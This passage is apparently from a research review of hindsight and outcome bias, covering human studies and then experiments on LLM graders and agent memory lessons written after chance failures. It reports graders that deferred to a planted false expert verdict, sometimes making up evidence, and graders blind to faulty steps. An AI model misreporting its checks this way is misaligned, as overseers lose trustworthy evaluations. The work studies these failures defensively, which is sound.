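Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case in a preregistered study of 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, an effect size (d) of 1.10. When the patient made the decision, d was 0.77. Among 44 participants who said outcomes should not count, d was still 0.64, though with so few people the true value could be much smaller or larger.

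Most participants in that study said that outcomes should count, so they were not violating their own standard. Some may have meant the possible outcomes rather than the actual one, and possible outcomes do matter to a decision. The study also had no comparison group that was not told the result, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

### When a bad result is fair evidence

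Judging a decision by its outcome is reasonable when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Suppose that 80% of physicians choose operations carefully and lose 8% of their patients, while the other 20% choose carelessly and lose 30%. If a judge knows only that a patient died, the probability that the physician was careless rises from 20% to 48%. Baron and Hershey make this argument using space-shuttle accidents. They write that, with no other information, it is reasonable to suspect at first that a bad outcome came from a bad decision. Outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to hide what they knew.

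A bad outcome is weaker evidence of a bad decision when the judge knows more about how the decision was made. If the case file shows that the physician weighed an 8% risk correctly, the patient's death is no further evidence against the decision. The writer of an agent's reflection usually has the trajectory, so it can read what the agent saw before it acted. A writer that receives only a short summary of the attempt has better reason to treat failure as a sign of a poor choice.

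### Three forms of "I knew it all along"

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews evidence that the bias has three partly separate components. Each could appear in a written reflection, as the last column of the table illustrates with the agent that exported sales records and saw tool A fail.

| Component | Typical thought | How researchers measure it | In a reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
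| Memory distortion | "I said it would happen" | Compare the remembered prediction with the recorded one | "I expected A to fail." |
| Inevitability | "It had to happen" | Ask how likely the outcome was, or whether another was possible | "A was bound to fail." |
| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen" | Ask whether the person could have predicted it | "I could see from the log that A would fail." |

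A reader can check the claim about memory only if the agent stated an expectation before it called A. A writer could make the claims about inevitability and foreseeability without misremembering anything, for example by quoting the trajectory accurately and still concluding that the failure was obvious.

Knowing the result can also make it seem less foreseeable. People who feel they were in control of a situation that went wrong sometimes insist that nobody could have seen it coming, which spares them blame, while bystanders more often claim they knew it would happen.

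How inevitable a result seems depends most on how it is explained, and reflections are written to explain results. According to Roese and Vohs, hindsight bias increases with the quality of the story that connects the events. A surprising result can also increase it, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Thinking about alternatives can make a result seem either less or more certain. An athlete's defeat seems less certain when people think she might have won, but it can seem more certain when they think she would have won if she had trained harder, because that thought supplies a cause. Lessons such as "the export would have worked with B" also supply a cause. People tend to stop at the first plausible cause, so a neat explanation can end the search for a better one.

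Hindsight can also make people believe they knew something earlier than they did. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people watched or read a series of events and repeatedly estimated how likely one ending was. After learning the ending, they tried to reproduce their estimates. They remembered correctly how their confidence had risen but placed each rise too early, an error that resembles hindsight leakage.

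### Forgetting a choice within minutes

The participants who recalled Nixon's trips had weeks or months to forget. *I would not have done that* (Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 500 people across three experiments and found similar distortions after about two minutes.

In the first experiment, 300 people searched a grid of 36 squares for hidden black ones and lost a point for every white square they touched. After three more rounds, they saw the first grid again with all the black squares marked, and could earn a bonus of up to $2 by repeating their original guesses, including the mistakes. On average, they had touched 13.78 white squares the first time but touched only 8.61 the second time. Participants were partly aware of this, since 60% said they had touched fewer white squares the second time, but those who believed they had matched their original number were still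 almost five short. Another 49 people were asked only to estimate how many white squares they had touched, and they also guessed too low, at 7.29 instead of 12.49.

Part of this could be ordinary forgetting, since a person who forgets some guesses will report fewer misses. The other two experiments required one choice per trial, so participants made the same number of choices whether they did well or badly. On each trial, they picked one of three boxes, hoping for gems instead of stones, and then saw what all three contained. Later they saw the same boxes again and tried to repeat their choices. They repeated 70% of correct choices and 63% of wrong ones in one experiment, and 69% and 62% in the other.

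Those figures alone don't prove that people remember successes better. Someone who has forgotten a choice and chooses again will pick the correct box more often, having since learned where the gems tend to be. Sawa and colleagues checked the errors for signs of this. One of the three positions never held gems, and many participants learned to avoid it. When people failed to reproduce a correct choice, two wrong boxes remained, so random guesses would have landed on the empty position half the time. They chose it in only 40% of such cases in one experiment and 38% in the other. In about 65% of errors, they chose a box with a higher number, which indicated more potential gems. People seem to fill gaps in memory with the choice that makes sense to them now.

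Learning a rule did not always distort memory. In the grid experiment, half the participants could discover that the later boards were symmetrical. They did better on those boards, but their memory of the first round was no more distorted than the other participants' memory. In the last experiment, participants learned the rule about the empty position and saw the location of the gems while they tried to remember. This did not strengthen their preference for correct choices, which counts against the idea that they were knowingly giving better answers. But they were more confident when they correctly recalled a success than when they correctly recalled a failure.

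### What people do next

A biased judgment of a past decision matters most if it changes the next one. Professional sport can be used to test whether it does, because a team that loses by a point has usually played about as well as one that wins by a point. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lefgren, Platt and Price, in which basketball coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. This is similar to an agent giving up tool A after one unlucky night. The study shows that luck can change experienced professionals' strategies, but not that the new strategies were worse.

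Laboratory evidence supports this. In another study that Aiyer and colleagues cite, the results of risky investments affected people's trust in a financial agent even though chance had determined those results. Roese and Vohs describe a horse-racing experiment in which encouraging hindsight bias made people more confident and more willing to place similar bets. They also report that investment bankers with a stronger hindsight bias earn less, though other differences between bankers might explain this correlation.

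### The case for updating

In 2000 Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer proposed that hindsight bias is a by-product of updating knowledge after feedback, which helps people answer later questions. On their account, a person who can't recall an earlier answer works it out again from what they now know. For example, someone who guesses that one city is larger than another, and then learns that it is smaller, may also revise a vague belief about the first city's industry. When they later try to reconstruct their guess, the revised belief leads them toward the right answer.

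Newer experiments lend this view some support. In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) set out to replicate a 2023 study by Groß and others. According to Kreis and colleagues, people in the 2023 study showed hindsight bias about objects they had judged earlier, even when they had learned only the true values of other objects of the same type. Their estimates for new objects also improved. A method that eliminated the bias by blocking such learning would therefore also prevent this improvement.

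The explanation fits memory distortion best. It doesn't account for the ratings of Baron and Hershey's gambles, because people can't learn anything from one spin of a fair roulette wheel when they've been told the odds.

Roese and Vohs argue that whether it is a mistake to use new knowledge depends on what people use it for. A physician should use today's X-ray, which shows a tumor, to choose today's treatment, but it is a mistake to use that image to decide what another physician should have seen in an earlier, unclear X-ray. When an agent reflects on a result, it often uses the result in both ways, to guide its next attempt and to judge its last one.

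Replacing old beliefs also erases the record of how wrong they were. Fischhoff argues that if past events seem predictable, people test their rules for understanding the world too weakly and find little reason to change them. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence, which could make past events look unsurprising and leave people often surprised by future ones. A person can benefit from updating without losing the record by adopting the new estimate and keeping a note of the old one.

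### Which instructions helped

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012) reviews studies in which telling people about the bias and asking them to avoid it had no effect. Repeated testing with feedback did not reduce it significantly either. In Fischhoff's experiments, telling people to ignore the outcome lowered the average shift from 10.8 points to only 9.2, a difference that chance could explain.

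The best-known remedy for hindsight bias is to consider how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, which Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason for each of the competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias, though some remained. Roese and Vohs call the strategy consistently effective, but Wu and colleagues report that, across five studies with 18 questions, it significantly reduced the bias on 10 and increased it on 2. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was, on average, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it by any method than in other studies.

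The failures may occur partly because people treat difficulty as evidence. Someone who struggles to think of ten alternative outcomes may conclude that there were no realistic ones. Asking for two works better than asking for ten, and Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three.

Restoring people's earlier point of view seems more promising, although the evidence is limited. A small 1987 study by Davies found less bias when people could read notes of what they had thought before learning the outcome. Wu and colleagues studied the bias using blurred photographs that slowly became clearer. One group judged whether each photograph contained a person, and evaluators estimated how many in that group had said yes. Evaluators who had first seen the sharp photograph gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher for pictures with people than for equally difficult pictures without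 them. The gap was 18 points for evaluators who had read the answer in words and 8 for those who hadn't been given the answer. These gaps appeared even though all the evaluators could earn money for accuracy. In a later experiment, evaluators showed less bias when they also saw where the original viewers had looked.

Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to the decision maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias. The only method that Wu and colleagues consider somewhat reliable against hindsight bias is telling people that the reported outcome was false, which is of little use when the outcome really happened.

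### What carries over to language models

People wrote much of the text that language models learn from, including accident reports, match analyses and case reviews by writers who knew the outcome. A model could learn from such text to describe results as inevitable, even if it lacks the mental processes that lead people to do so, such as protecting their self-esteem or misremembering. When the full trajectory is in its prompt, a model can reread what the agent chose, which Sawa and colleagues' participants could not do. But if the agent kept only a summary, the model has to reconstruct the missing reasons from what it knows now.

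The methods of these experiments can be applied to AI models more safely than the explanations for their results, because researchers can measure a difference between verdicts whatever causes it. They can also start a new session in which the same model has never seen the outcome, which is impossible with people.

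## Whether language models judge differently when told the outcome

If two friends drive home equally drunk and only one hits a pedestrian, people usually judge that driver more harshly, partly because the accident makes the risk seem larger in retrospect. An early test of language models, *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023), repeated a published experiment on this effect from research on legal judgment, using GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

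### One case, two endings

Each model read about a risky act and estimated how likely harm was. It was then told that the act had ended either badly or without incident, and answered six questions. Two were about probability: how likely harm had been, and how much reason the person had to expect no harm. The others were about recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 answered all six differently depending on the ending, with effect sizes (d) from 1.43 to 5.97. The largest effect in people was 0.83. Gemini Pro's answers differed only on the two probability questions, but just 28 of its 100 responses were usable.

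Part of the gap in d between models and people arises because d measures a difference relative to the spread of individual answers, and the models' answers had only about half the spread of people's. With that smaller spread, the largest human difference would have given a d of about 1.5. The smaller spread could explain the weakest effects in the models but not the strongest.

In a second experiment, the models read both endings together and did not make a first estimate. GPT-4 now put the probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 valid runs, and its ratings of recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly. It still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending. For Claude 2.1, the effect on negligence fell from 5.77 to 1.73, but the effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37. Most of Llama 2's effects grew. GPT-4, at least, could treat the two cases alike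 on some measures when it saw both endings, but a model writing a reflection normally sees only the ending that happened.

Some shifts in these ratings are justified. If a case gives no odds, one accident is some evidence that accidents are likely; under a uniform prior, it raises the estimated probability from 50% to 67%. The outcome should not affect ratings of negligence, which depends on what the person could have known beforehand. Whether it should affect blame and punishment is debatable, since many legal systems punish a drunk driver more severely for injuring someone. The ratings are also weak evidence of what a model would learn, because a model could rate a drunk driver who injured someone as more negligent than one who didn't, and still advise both not to drive drunk.

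Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, included hindsight bias in a set of 30,000 tests covering 30 biases and 20 models. In each test, a model answers two nearly identical versions of a management problem in separate calls, and the difference between the versions is meant to trigger the bias. The score is

k × (|d₁| − |d₂|) / max(|d₁|, |d₂|)

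where d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two answers from their reference values and k is a constant. Because of the division, a change in distance from 1 to 2 counts three times as much as a change from 5 to 6. Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models. That establishes that hindsight bias occurs outside legal cases, but not that it is common or that it would lead a manager to a worse decision.

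### Outcomes a model already knows

The outcome of a case may be in a model's training text even if the prompt leaves it out. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, tested when a model uses such information. They gave GPT-4o mini transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss results with investors, and asked it to score business sentiment in a given month from −1 to 1. They added one sentence to half the prompts, telling the model that the score would later help predict that month's stock returns.

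The transcripts came from large American companies between 2022 and 2024, and the model's training data ended on October 1, 2023. It could therefore have read about the returns in the earlier months but not in the later ones. To measure how well the scores predicted returns, Cao and colleagues calculated the monthly profit from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and selling the fifth with the lowest:

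| Prompt | Months before the training cutoff | Months after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| States the purpose of the score | 1.55% | 2.27% |
| Does not state it | 1.07% | 2.24% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The advantage disappeared after the cutoff, which suggests that the extra sentence led the model to use memorized information about later events. If the sentence had helped the model read the transcripts better, the advantage should have continued. The data cover only 36 months, and the difference between the two periods was barely significant in a regression (p = 0.046), so an unusual stretch in the market could have contributed. But Gemini 2.5 also lost its advantage at its own cutoff, more than a year later, which makes that explanation less likely. An earlier exchange about whether sentiment scores predict returns had nearly the same effect as an explicit statement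 of purpose.

In one example, Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to score First Republic Bank for a period ending on April 28, 2023, three days before regulators seized the bank. When the prompt stated the purpose, GPT-5's written reasoning mentioned "their failure on May 1, 2023" and the score was −0.55. When the prompt left out the purpose, the reasoning discussed only what the managers had said and the score was 0.3.

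The score of −0.55 may well describe the bank better, since it had been losing deposits since March. A careful analyst could have reached a similar score in April, but not by citing an event in May. The score therefore contains hindsight leakage as a measure of what the transcript conveyed. A model trained to produce such scores from transcripts would learn to give answers that the transcripts don't support. Cao and colleagues didn't train a model this way, so their experiment can't show how much damage it would do.

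Clinical records can raise the same problem. *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, a study by Matsuura and others that Zhu and colleagues cite, is about how exposure to future data affects a model's judgment. As with Roese and Vohs's X-rays, whether such an effect is an error depends on whether the model is choosing a treatment or judging an earlier diagnosis.

### Graders that see only the final reply

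Agent trajectories are now too numerous and too long for people to read, so developers often use a language model to grade them. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) examined what such a grader misses if it sees only the user's request and the agent's final reply.

The test used a simulated customer-support desk with a written procedure. For example, the agent must check that an order is eligible before paying a refund. A script handled each case correctly, and a program then inserted a single fault into a copy of the run. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. In one of these, the agent skipped the eligibility check but still paid the right amount if the customer was due a full refund, which made the run a lucky success.

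The grader was Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model that Mohammadi ran on a local computer. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. These rates don't show that it detected the faults, because it received identical text for the matching correct runs and flagged those just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends a measure called paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their correct counterparts flagged, which was zero for these faults.

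When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself, missing 82% of the cases in which the agent had invented a promise. The even smaller Llama 3.1 8B also saw every step, but it flagged all the correct runs too. Qwen's paired discrimination on the hidden faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69 when it still saw every step but was told to judge only the reply.

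The grader that saw only replies was not showing outcome bias, because the replies contained no evidence of these faults. It would be a mistake to treat its verdict as a judgment of how the agent worked. Mohammadi kept the reply fixed and changed the steps, whereas a test of outcome bias would keep the steps fixed and change the result.

### A false verdict given in advance

Some graders can run code, query databases and open files to check an agent's work for themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ability protects them from a misleading verdict. The study used four models as graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, on five sets of tasks. Each grader judged every attempt three times without help, then three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and reached the opposite verdict.

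Every grader abandoned some correct verdicts on every set of tasks, up to 40% of them in the worst case. In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The grader confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but with the note in its prompt, it still marked the attempt as a failure. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models (67% and 75%), the grader similarly investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In other cases graders stopped investigating early or made up evidence.

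The Claude models changed correct verdicts slightly more often when they took more steps to investigate. This correlation is weak, and task difficulty could explain it, since harder tasks could both require more steps and leave more room for doubt. The two other models changed correct verdicts less often when they took more steps.

Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, that the expert is right 90% of the time, that the grader's own checks are right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If the grader judges an attempt successful and the expert reports a failure, the chance that the attempt succeeded is only 31%. If the grader's checks are right 95% of the time, the chance is 68%, and the grader should keep its verdict. Counting 200 rows in a database is even more reliable than that, so deferring there was a mistake. The note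 always contradicted the grader's first verdict, so it was correct whenever that verdict was wrong, and it also led to some useful corrections.

Brown and colleagues also varied the wording for Sonnet 4.6 when it was identifying the types of error in a failed attempt. A note asserting that an error was present influenced the model much more than a request to check for it. Confident wording and a claim of expertise increased the effect. Instructions to write a lesson often include a similar assertion that the agent failed. These results suggest that if that assertion is wrong, a model may explain the supposed failure instead of questioning it, even when it can inspect the trajectory. Brown and colleagues did not ask their graders to write lessons, so this is an inference.

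### How a wrong grade becomes a wrong label

Software may use a grade to decide which attempts go into the fine-tuning data, or whether the model that writes lessons gets the instruction for successes or the one for failures. The grader's mistakes then become part of what the agent learns from.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds and skips the eligibility check in 100 of them, but the skipped check never changes the reply. A grader that is given only the reply flags 40% of the runs with the check and 40% of those without it. Discarding the flagged runs leaves 540 with the check and 60 without it. The share of skipped checks is still 10%, so a model that copies the remaining runs will learn to skip the check as often as before. The developer has also lost 400 runs and may believe that the rest have been properly vetted.

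A grader can also do harm by failing a sound attempt, because the model that writes the lesson then has to explain a failure that never occurred. On four of the five task sets Brown and colleagues used, false reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where the trajectories often included tests that the agent's code had passed.

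Neither Mohammadi nor Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the grades. A few random errors might make little difference among thousands of good labels, but errors that always favor the same shortcut are more dangerous because collecting more data adds more of them.

### Reacting to the latest result

A model also has to decide how much weight to give one result. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), people and two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between two options 100 times. They were not told the odds, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid.

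The rule "choose whichever option did better last time" matched, on average, 67% of people's choices and 78% to 91% of the models', depending on the model and how it received the history. In one task, the risky option usually gained a point but lost 10 points one time in ten. After such a loss, the models mostly avoided that option for one round and then chose it almost as often as before. People reacted least to the loss about three rounds later, then gradually became more cautious again.

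The models relied on the latest round about as heavily when every prompt listed all earlier choices and payoffs, so missing information does not explain the behavior. In another task, one option gave 9 points half the time, and the other gave 6 points whenever the first gave nothing. Always choosing the first option earns an average of 4.5 points per round, while choosing whichever option won the previous round earns 3.75. Giving recent results extra weight makes sense if the odds may be changing, which the instructions did not rule out, but after dozens of rounds without a trend, relying only on the last one ignores most of the evidence.

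This experiment is closer to learning than a single verdict is, because earlier results could affect later choices. But the models kept nothing they learned after the conversation ended. They also saw each time the result the other option would have given, so they could correct an overreaction in the next round. The export agent can't do this once it gives up tool A, because it no longer sees that tool's results.

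### Defending an earlier choice

A model that reviews its own work also knows which option it chose. Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to credit an option with better qualities because one chose it. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, first adapted a memory experiment for 17 older models. Each model read about pairs of options with ten features each, chose one option from each pair, and then had to say which option each feature belonged to. Most models attributed positive features more accurately to the options they had chosen than to those they had rejected, even though they could look up the answers in the conversation. Larger models generally showed less bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

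These were plain errors, since the correct answers were in the prompt. Zhuang and colleagues then tested interpretation instead of memory. One agent chose between two job candidates, each with three positive, three negative and three neutral traits. A second agent saw the choice and explained what the neutral traits suggested. Across 19 models, the explanations of the chosen candidate's neutral traits were mostly neutral or favorable, while every model's explanations of the rejected candidate's neutral traits were negative on average.

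The second result is harder to interpret. The traits differed between candidates, so a model may have chosen one for good reasons and then interpreted that candidate's neutral traits favorably. GPT-4o scored how strongly each explanation supported the choice, and its scores may have been biased, although three of the researchers checked a sample of them. Assigning the choice at random and telling the model it had made that choice would separate the effect of having chosen from the reasons for choosing.

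The candidates in this experiment were never hired, so no result contradicted the choice. When a model reflects on a failed attempt, outcome bias could lead it to condemn a sound choice, or choice-supportive bias could lead it to excuse a poor one. To find out which happens, an experiment would have to control the quality of the decision and its result separately, then examine the lesson the model writes.

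## Experiments on lessons written from luck or from failures that never happened

In October 2026 Nakayashiki set the quality of a decision independently of its result, had a model write a lesson about the decision, and measured whether the lesson changed what the model chose next. The decisions took place in the same 256 small worlds that two of the lessons quoted at the start came from.

### Four versions of one run

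Each world is a routine task, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, with two tools that cost the same. A log covers the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, so one more result could never change which tool has the higher success rate. In half of the worlds, the log includes a note that failures are independent one-off events. In the other half, it contains only the counts.

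Nakayashiki scripted four versions of the previous run for each world. In two, the agent reads the log and picks the better tool because it is more reliable. In the other two, it picks the worse tool and gives no reason. Each choice ends in success in one version and a temporary error in the other, so the two runs with the sound decision are identical up to the last step.

A model wrote lessons from all four runs. A new session of the same model, called the reader, then received the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note. It named the tool it would call first in the next run but did not call it. The reader could check any lesson against the log and already had the result the lesson was based on, so the lesson contained no new evidence about either tool.

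Eleven models produced 33,789 lessons and 90,084 valid answers in one day for about $543. Nakayashiki had published the worlds, the prompts and the analysis code before the first call, so the results could not influence the choice of what to measure.

### One instruction for successes, another for failures

The experiments generated lessons using slightly modified versions of ReasoningBank's writing instructions. In the original system, described in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025), a model first judges whether an attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The verdict determines whether the writer gets the failure instruction described earlier or the success instruction, which is to explain why the attempt worked and extract strategies from it. The failure instruction in the released code also includes a request for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which is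 missing from the printed version. The verdict therefore determines both the kind of text the model has to write and the information it has when writing.

Some evidence suggests that lessons from failures are useful. On 187 online-shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues report a success rate of 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% when they added lessons from failures. The last increase amounts to six tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ReasoningBank three times on the same tasks with a different model. Their best and worst runs also differed by six tasks, so the benefit of the failure lessons is less certain than the benefit of memory as a whole.

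The judge was right about only 72.7% of the shopping attempts, so it sent some of them to the wrong instruction. But when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, the agent's success rate hardly changed. Either most of the mistaken lessons did little harm on these tasks, or the useful lessons made up for the harm.

### Separating the lesson from the bad news

A reader might give up a tool merely because it has just failed, with or without a lesson. Nakayashiki therefore varied the saved note while keeping everything else the same. For each previous run, the reader saw one of these:

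- the lesson written from that run, under the original instructions or one of two modified versions
- the lesson written from the same decision with the opposite result, again in three versions
- a true but irrelevant fact about the task
- an order to use the worse tool on every run, without a reason

The main measure is a difference in differences. Let Y be the share of readers who name the worse tool. After a sound decision, the measure is

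effect = (Y[failure, lesson] − Y[success, lesson]) − (Y[failure, irrelevant fact] − Y[success, irrelevant fact])

where "lesson" means the one that matches the reported result. The first bracket shows how much the choice depends on the result when readers have the matching lesson. The second shows how much it depends on the result anyway, and subtracting it leaves the part that comes from adding the lesson.

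Averaged over the 11 models, the readers named the worse tool at these rates after a sound decision:

| Saved note | Previous run failed | Previous run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Order to use the worse tool | 17.6% | 15.0% |

The effect is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 11.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 12.6). With an irrelevant fact in memory, readers almost always recognized that one failure was no reason to switch, but some failed to recognize this when they read a lesson that their own model had written about the same failure.

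One such lesson does modest harm in practice. If the tools succeed 86.5% and 60% of the time, the midpoints of their ranges, 11.2 extra wrong choices per hundred cause about three extra failures. The lesson also had almost no influence when the reader learned that the better tool had just succeeded, so these results do not show that one bad night would make an agent give up a good tool for months.

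### Where the effect was large

The effect was 4.2 points in worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18.1 points in worlds where it didn't. The worlds without the statement therefore account for about four fifths of the average effect. In those worlds, a careful reader could suspect that the better tool had developed a fault, so only the 4.2 points are clearly an error.

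The results from the other worlds are still some evidence. Readers with the irrelevant fact had the same grounds for suspicion, yet they switched in fewer than 1% of cases. Following the lesson may have been reasonable, because readers knew only that the notes came from earlier runs and could have assumed that the writer had seen more than the log showed. Likewise, an agent with a large memory seldom knows how much evidence is behind a note.

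The effect also varied widely between models. It was 35.2 points for Qwen 3.8 Max, 27.7 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 16.6 for Mistral Large 4. It was between 10 and 13 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7, and smaller for Claude Haiku 5.5 (4.7) and GPT-6 Luna (3.1). GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 always chose the better tool in the four conditions that the formula compares. Because each model read its own lessons, a model with a small effect may have written better lessons or been better at ignoring bad ones.

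How often the lessons mention the worse tool does not show whether readers will switch to it. Two thirds of Opus 5.5's lessons from these failures named the worse tool, yet their readers kept the better one. None of Grok 4.7's lessons named it, but their readers switched in 10.5% of cases.

A model's obedience to plain orders also does not predict whether these lessons will affect it. Kimi K3 never followed the unexplained order to use the worse tool in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 followed it four times, but lessons from chance failures shifted both models toward that tool. A developer who tested an agent's memory only by planting bad commands would have missed the problem in these two models.

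### A sensible lesson and a wrong choice

One of the printed examples, from Qwen 3.8 Max, involves a backup task. The better tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs (85%) and the worse one in 196 (54%), and failures were independent, according to the log. The scripted agent chose the better tool, received an error and had to stop because the run allowed no retry.

Qwen's lesson is titled "Fall back to the other backup tool when the first backup tool fails". It applies when a backup call returns an error "and the task still allows another action", and it recommends trying the other tool in the same run. The reasons it gives are that failures are independent and that the tools cost the same.

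The reader then chose the worse tool for the next scheduled backup. It explained that the better tool had just failed and that "stored guidance says to fall back to the alternate backup tool immediately". When the irrelevant fact replaced the lesson, the reader chose the better tool, because the earlier failure did not affect the new run.

The lesson is sound advice for the middle of a failed run, when one tool has returned an error and cannot be called again. A 54% chance of completing the backup is then better than none. But the reader applied the lesson without that condition. A new run starts with both tools available, and because failures are independent, the reader should ignore the last one and take the 85% chance.

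The lesson contains no invented cause, no claim that the failure was predictable and no judgment that the original choice was bad, so it would pass a check for hindsight rationalization. Other lessons contain a faulty judgment, such as Grok 4.7's description of historical success rates as a weak tie-break. The 11.6% therefore measures how often a lesson written after bad luck led to a worse choice, which is a broader problem than rationalization. Nakayashiki did not count how many of the switches came from bad advice and how many from good advice applied in the wrong situation.

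The second kind of error also occurs outside this experiment. As described earlier, Lee and colleagues found that agents often applied sound memory items beyond their scope. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested free-form lessons that models wrote after single attempts. Many lessons improved performance on similar tasks but reduced it on borderline ones, where the advice no longer applied. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones.

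### Lucky successes

When the agent had carelessly picked the worse tool and it happened to work, readers named that tool in 0.4% of cases with the matching lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. The effect, calculated with the same formula as before but with success and failure swapped, was 0.2 points (confidence interval −0.1 to 0.5). Only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed any sign of a problem, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact.

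Nakayashiki suggests that the failure instruction may explain the difference, because it implies that something went wrong and invites a change. After a lucky success, by contrast, the evidence in the log is against the tool that worked. The scripts might also contribute, because the agent gives no reason for picking the worse tool, so a lesson writer has no argument to repeat.

An agent without such a log may be less well protected. Ye and colleagues describe an agent that had to find distances on a map website that sometimes failed to load. When it did, the agent used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, and the agent, which had no table showing how often the estimates were right, stored the trick as a lesson. The earlier the trick entered memory, the more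 often the agent used it in later tasks.

### Two changes to the writing instructions

Nakayashiki tested two remedies. One, the decision-quality note, adds three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions. They tell the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the result, and to recommend a different action "only if the decision was unsound given that information". They also state that one result alone cannot show whether the choice was good. With the note, the rate at which agents chose the worse tool after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%.

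The other remedy replaces the two instructions with a single neutral one for both results, and also invites the writer to say that no change is needed. The rate fell to 3.1%, but the experiment can't show whether the neutral wording or the invitation to recommend no change made the difference.

The table gives the rates after a chance failure for the six models with the largest effects. With the irrelevant fact, the rate was 4.3% for Qwen and zero for the other five.

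| Model | Original instructions | Single neutral instruction | With decision-quality note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

By the rule Nakayashiki set in advance, the note reduced harm for three of these models (DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok), and the neutral instruction reduced it for all of them except Mistral.

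One lesson that Mistral wrote with the note in its instructions suggests why the note can fail. The lesson recommends switching immediately after an error, "even if the first tool has higher historical reliability", but doesn't criticize the choice of tool. The reader again applied this advice to the start of the next run. A note about the quality of the decision doesn't stop a writer from adding a recovery procedure, which the rest of the instruction explicitly requests. This is only one example, and it can't explain why the same note worked completely for Gemini.

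Both remedies might also suppress lessons that an agent needs. Every failure in the experiment was temporary and uninformative, so an instruction that made models ignore all failures would have received a perfect score. If an error showed that a service had closed for good, a writer who took the last sentence of the note literally could not recommend the other tool, because the original choice was still sound. The neutral instruction permits this recommendation but also makes it easy to say nothing. A fair test would include both temporary and permanent failures, and count both unwarranted lessons and missed ones.

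The failure instruction that Lee and colleagues use defines a cause of failure as a decision that the agent "made, or did not make", which excludes bad luck. For each cause, the writer has to cite what happened next in the trajectory. An invented file size should fail this requirement, but a chance failure might pass, because the trajectory does show a call to the better tool followed by an error.

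### How far the result reaches

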